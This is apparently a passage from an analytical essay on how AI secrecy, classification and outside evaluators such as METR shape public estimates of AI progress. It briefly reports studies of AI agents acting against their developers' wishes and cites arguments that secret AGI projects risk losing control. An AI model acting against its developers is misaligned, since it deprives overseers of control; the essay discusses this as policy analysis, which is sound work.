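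Suppose the best model in any laboratory gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the public always sees it six months late. The best public model is then always 7 points behind but also gains 14 points a year, so outsiders underestimate how capable AI is but correctly judge how fast it is improving.

If the lag changes, they are wrong about the speed too:

points the public sees in a year = 14 × (1 − increase in the lag, in years)

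If the lag before release grew from three months to twelve within a year, the public would see a rise of 3.5 points when the real one was 14. Reports of a slowdown would follow, even though the test results behind them were all accurate. The opposite error is also possible. If a company that had been holding models back for a year began releasing them after three months, the public would see 24.5 points of progress in a year when the real gain was 14.

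A constant lag also delays news of a real acceleration. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the public wouldn't see the change until six months later, and by then its information would be 14 points behind instead of 7.

The main estimates are that AI methods become three or six times more efficient each year. Over two years, that compounds to 9 times at the lower rate and 36 times at the higher one. An outsider who knew the exact amount of computing power but assumed the lower rate when the higher one was correct would therefore understate effective compute by a factor of four.

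A fourfold error in estimating effective compute amounts to only about five months of progress. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises by 0.168 × ln(4) ≈ 0.23 when effective compute quadruples, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 a year. In this example, an outsider who could test the newest models but misjudged the methods would make a smaller error than one who had to rely on models a year old.

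### Three degrees of secrecy

Today's trade secrecy, a law that classified methods but let companies keep selling products, and a fully classified government project would affect the same six kinds of evidence very differently.

| Evidence | Trade secrets, as in 2026 | Classified methods, public products | Fully classified project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | Possible after release | Possible after release | Only older, commercial or foreign models |
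| Papers | Few from leading laboratories | None on classified methods | None from the project |
| Compute estimates | Possible, but often wrong | Worse if training details are secret | A rough upper limit from chips and power |
| Company disclosures | Voluntary and selective | Subject to official review | Replaced by official statements |
| Staff accounts | Risk of dismissal or a lawsuit | Risk of prison for describing methods | Risk of prison for describing most of the work |
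| Data centers | Visible | Visible | Visible, but with little to compare them to |

If the government classified only methods, outside observers could still test every model that companies sold, but they would lose most of their ability to explain the gains. Universities could study older methods and anything that Chinese laboratories published, as Patel and Han did, but each year they would learn less from that work about the American frontier.

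A strict reading of the rules might leave OpenAI's loss record unclassified, because it doesn't explain how to train a model. But a rival could infer from a sudden fall in the loss that some new approach is working. The officials reviewing the record would probably withhold it, since they would face far more blame for a damaging release than for an unnecessary refusal. They might also withhold Kaplan's correction about computing power.

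Outsiders could still work out a little of this themselves. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve without better pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the overall capability of the best open models, with a range of 35 to 75%. Ivanov needed the weights to measure the loss, and cautions that the result may not apply to closed models. Research like this could continue if the government classified American methods but left open models alone, and it would be one of the few ways left to separate the effects of different stages of training.

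Outsiders could not test the models of a fully classified project. The public would have only older American models, whatever commercial models the government still allowed, and Chinese models. Outsiders could watch new data centers go up and see the project's computing capacity double, but satellite photographs would not show the 36-fold gain in methods from the earlier illustration. If officials let the project publish discoveries, such as a new mathematical proof, outsiders could infer that it had a system able to find them, but they would not know how many attempts had failed or how much people had helped.

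The longer lag between training and release would matter most at the start. Suppose companies had been releasing models three months after training, and then a government project absorbed them and released nothing for a year. To the public, progress would appear to stop on the day the project began. Some people would take this as proof that AI had reached its limits, just as a large new effort was beginning. Others might assume that the project was making astonishing progress, as Flyorov inferred from the lack of fission papers in physics journals that the Americans were building a bomb. Neither group could run a test to show that the other was wrong.

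### Publishing capabilities but not methods

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes two arguments against this kind of secrecy. The first is that it makes losing control of AGI more likely, because if only a small, isolated group knows about the most advanced AI, very few people could notice that the plan for keeping it safe is wrong. The second is that a handful of people would hold the power of AGI, and nobody else would know enough to object to how they used it.

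The two arguments support disclosing different information. To restrain the people in charge, the public needs to know that the system exists and roughly what it can do. Outsiders need much more information to find a mistake in the safety plan, including details of how the developers trained the system to behave. A rule that made laboratories publish capabilities but let them hide methods would therefore address Kokotajlo's worry about power better than his worry about control.

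Requiring each company to report the index score of its best internal model, and the date its training finished, would also solve most of the problem of the lag. Outsiders would know the real pace of progress even when they could not use the model. The second calculation would still apply, since scores alone do not show whether progress came from better methods or more chips.

The usual reply is that capability results also help rivals by showing them what is possible and how hard they need to work, and by helping them decide where to use their chips. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after its release, having seen little more than what the model could do.

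This reply is persuasive when the result is a surprise. A rival may gain a great deal from learning that a model can do something nobody thought possible, but it learns little it could not have guessed from a report that the best internal model has gained another 4 points on a familiar index. The people with the most to lose from disclosure have also judged the competitive harm acceptable, at least for pretraining. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve 12 days later, while noting that laboratories rarely share such data.

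A fixed reporting delay would do even less harm to outside judgments. If companies reported each score three months late, the public would be about 3.5 points behind but would still see the true pace of progress. The delay would have to be constant, because a company that could choose when to report could make its progress look fast or slow.

Companies can also choose what to measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could game a limit on loss. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score poorly at predicting ordinary text. A company that wanted to look slower, perhaps to avoid regulation, could exploit such gaps between capability and score. One that wanted to impress investors could pick text that its model predicted well. Pachocki himself lists the difficulty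 of comparing companies as a problem with the measure.

An honest public summary can still omit details that outsiders need to judge AI progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but readers would probably have inferred a speedup well below 1.97.

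### Outside evaluators with privileged access

The public knows about the difference because METR had read both versions. Its work at Anthropic is the closest thing yet to a trial of a second remedy, in which outsiders whom both sides trust see the secrets and report their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

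METR estimated from the test scores that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80%, but described that judgment as very uncertain.

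Readers can examine the scores, but METR gave more weight to other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

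*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows what an outside analyst could learn from a partly redacted METR report. Davidson wanted to know whether AI that improves itself would keep accelerating. The public part of the report persuaded him that AI was already helping researchers much more than he had thought. He learned much less about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would soon limit the gains. METR said it had seen no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concluded that the evidence could still support either answer.

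Redactions seem to depend on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. A company can let an evaluator describe how its AI misbehaves without helping competitors much. But evidence about why its research is speeding up could reveal the research itself, so the pace of progress is one of the hardest subjects for an evaluator to report on.

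Giving evaluators privileged access still led to better public information than a company acting alone would probably have provided. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

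An earlier review shows how much evaluators themselves rely on public evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate. It rested partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. In a fully classified project, evaluators would still have their own tests, but they could not compare the results with the experience of thousands of outside users.

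Classification would also change the terms of access. METR could negotiate with Anthropic, and could have walked away and said so. Evaluators inside a classified project would need clearances, which the government could withdraw, and officials would review anything the evaluators wanted to publish. If officials classified the existence of a particular test, the evaluators might not even be allowed to say that a redaction had affected their conclusion. Readers would then be unable to tell a complete report from one missing its main evidence.

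Congress could protect some of METR's terms by law. The most valuable would be the rights to publish a conclusion in plain words, to state whether secret evidence supports it, and to record a disagreement with the government. The law would also have to specify what staff may tell an evaluator, so that an employee in Korbak's position would know beforehand. Members of Congress could also see the full evidence themselves. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that they subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report and whatever else the company knows. That would inform legislators, but voters would still have to trust them to describe the evidence accurately.

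### Timed declassification

The third remedy is to let secrets expire. This would not need a new law, at least for information that the government can classify under Executive Order 13526. An official could mark a training method for release after 18 months instead of the default ten years.

A short period of secrecy would suit most training methods, since even major ones have tended to stay exclusive for little more than a year. After two years, most serious rivals would have found the method, found something better, or stolen it. Some releases would still do harm, because a rival that had missed the method would benefit and an old method can be a useful part of a new one. Recipes that help someone make a weapon would need a separate, much longer period.

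Timed release comes too late for outsiders to judge current progress. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have moved 21 points since an 18-month-old document was written. Outsiders would be even further behind if AI research were accelerating, which is when the public might want to slow it down.

Releasing the evidence within a few years would improve later judgments more than current ones. Outsiders could compare their old estimates with the true figures, see whether they tended to guess too high or too low, and correct their methods. Outside cryptographers had to wait until 1997 to learn what GCHQ had known in 1973. Officials would also have a reason to be careful about their claims. Anyone who told Congress that a rival was two months behind would know that the evidence would come out within a few years, probably while they were still in public life.

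Declassification dates would have to be hard to postpone. If one official could extend a secret by signing a form, most secrets would probably last, because that official would be blamed for a harmful release but would face no consequences for keeping the public uninformed. A stricter rule could require a senior official to give written reasons for each extension and the government to publish the number of extensions granted. Outside observers would then know how much of the record was still missing without learning the methods.
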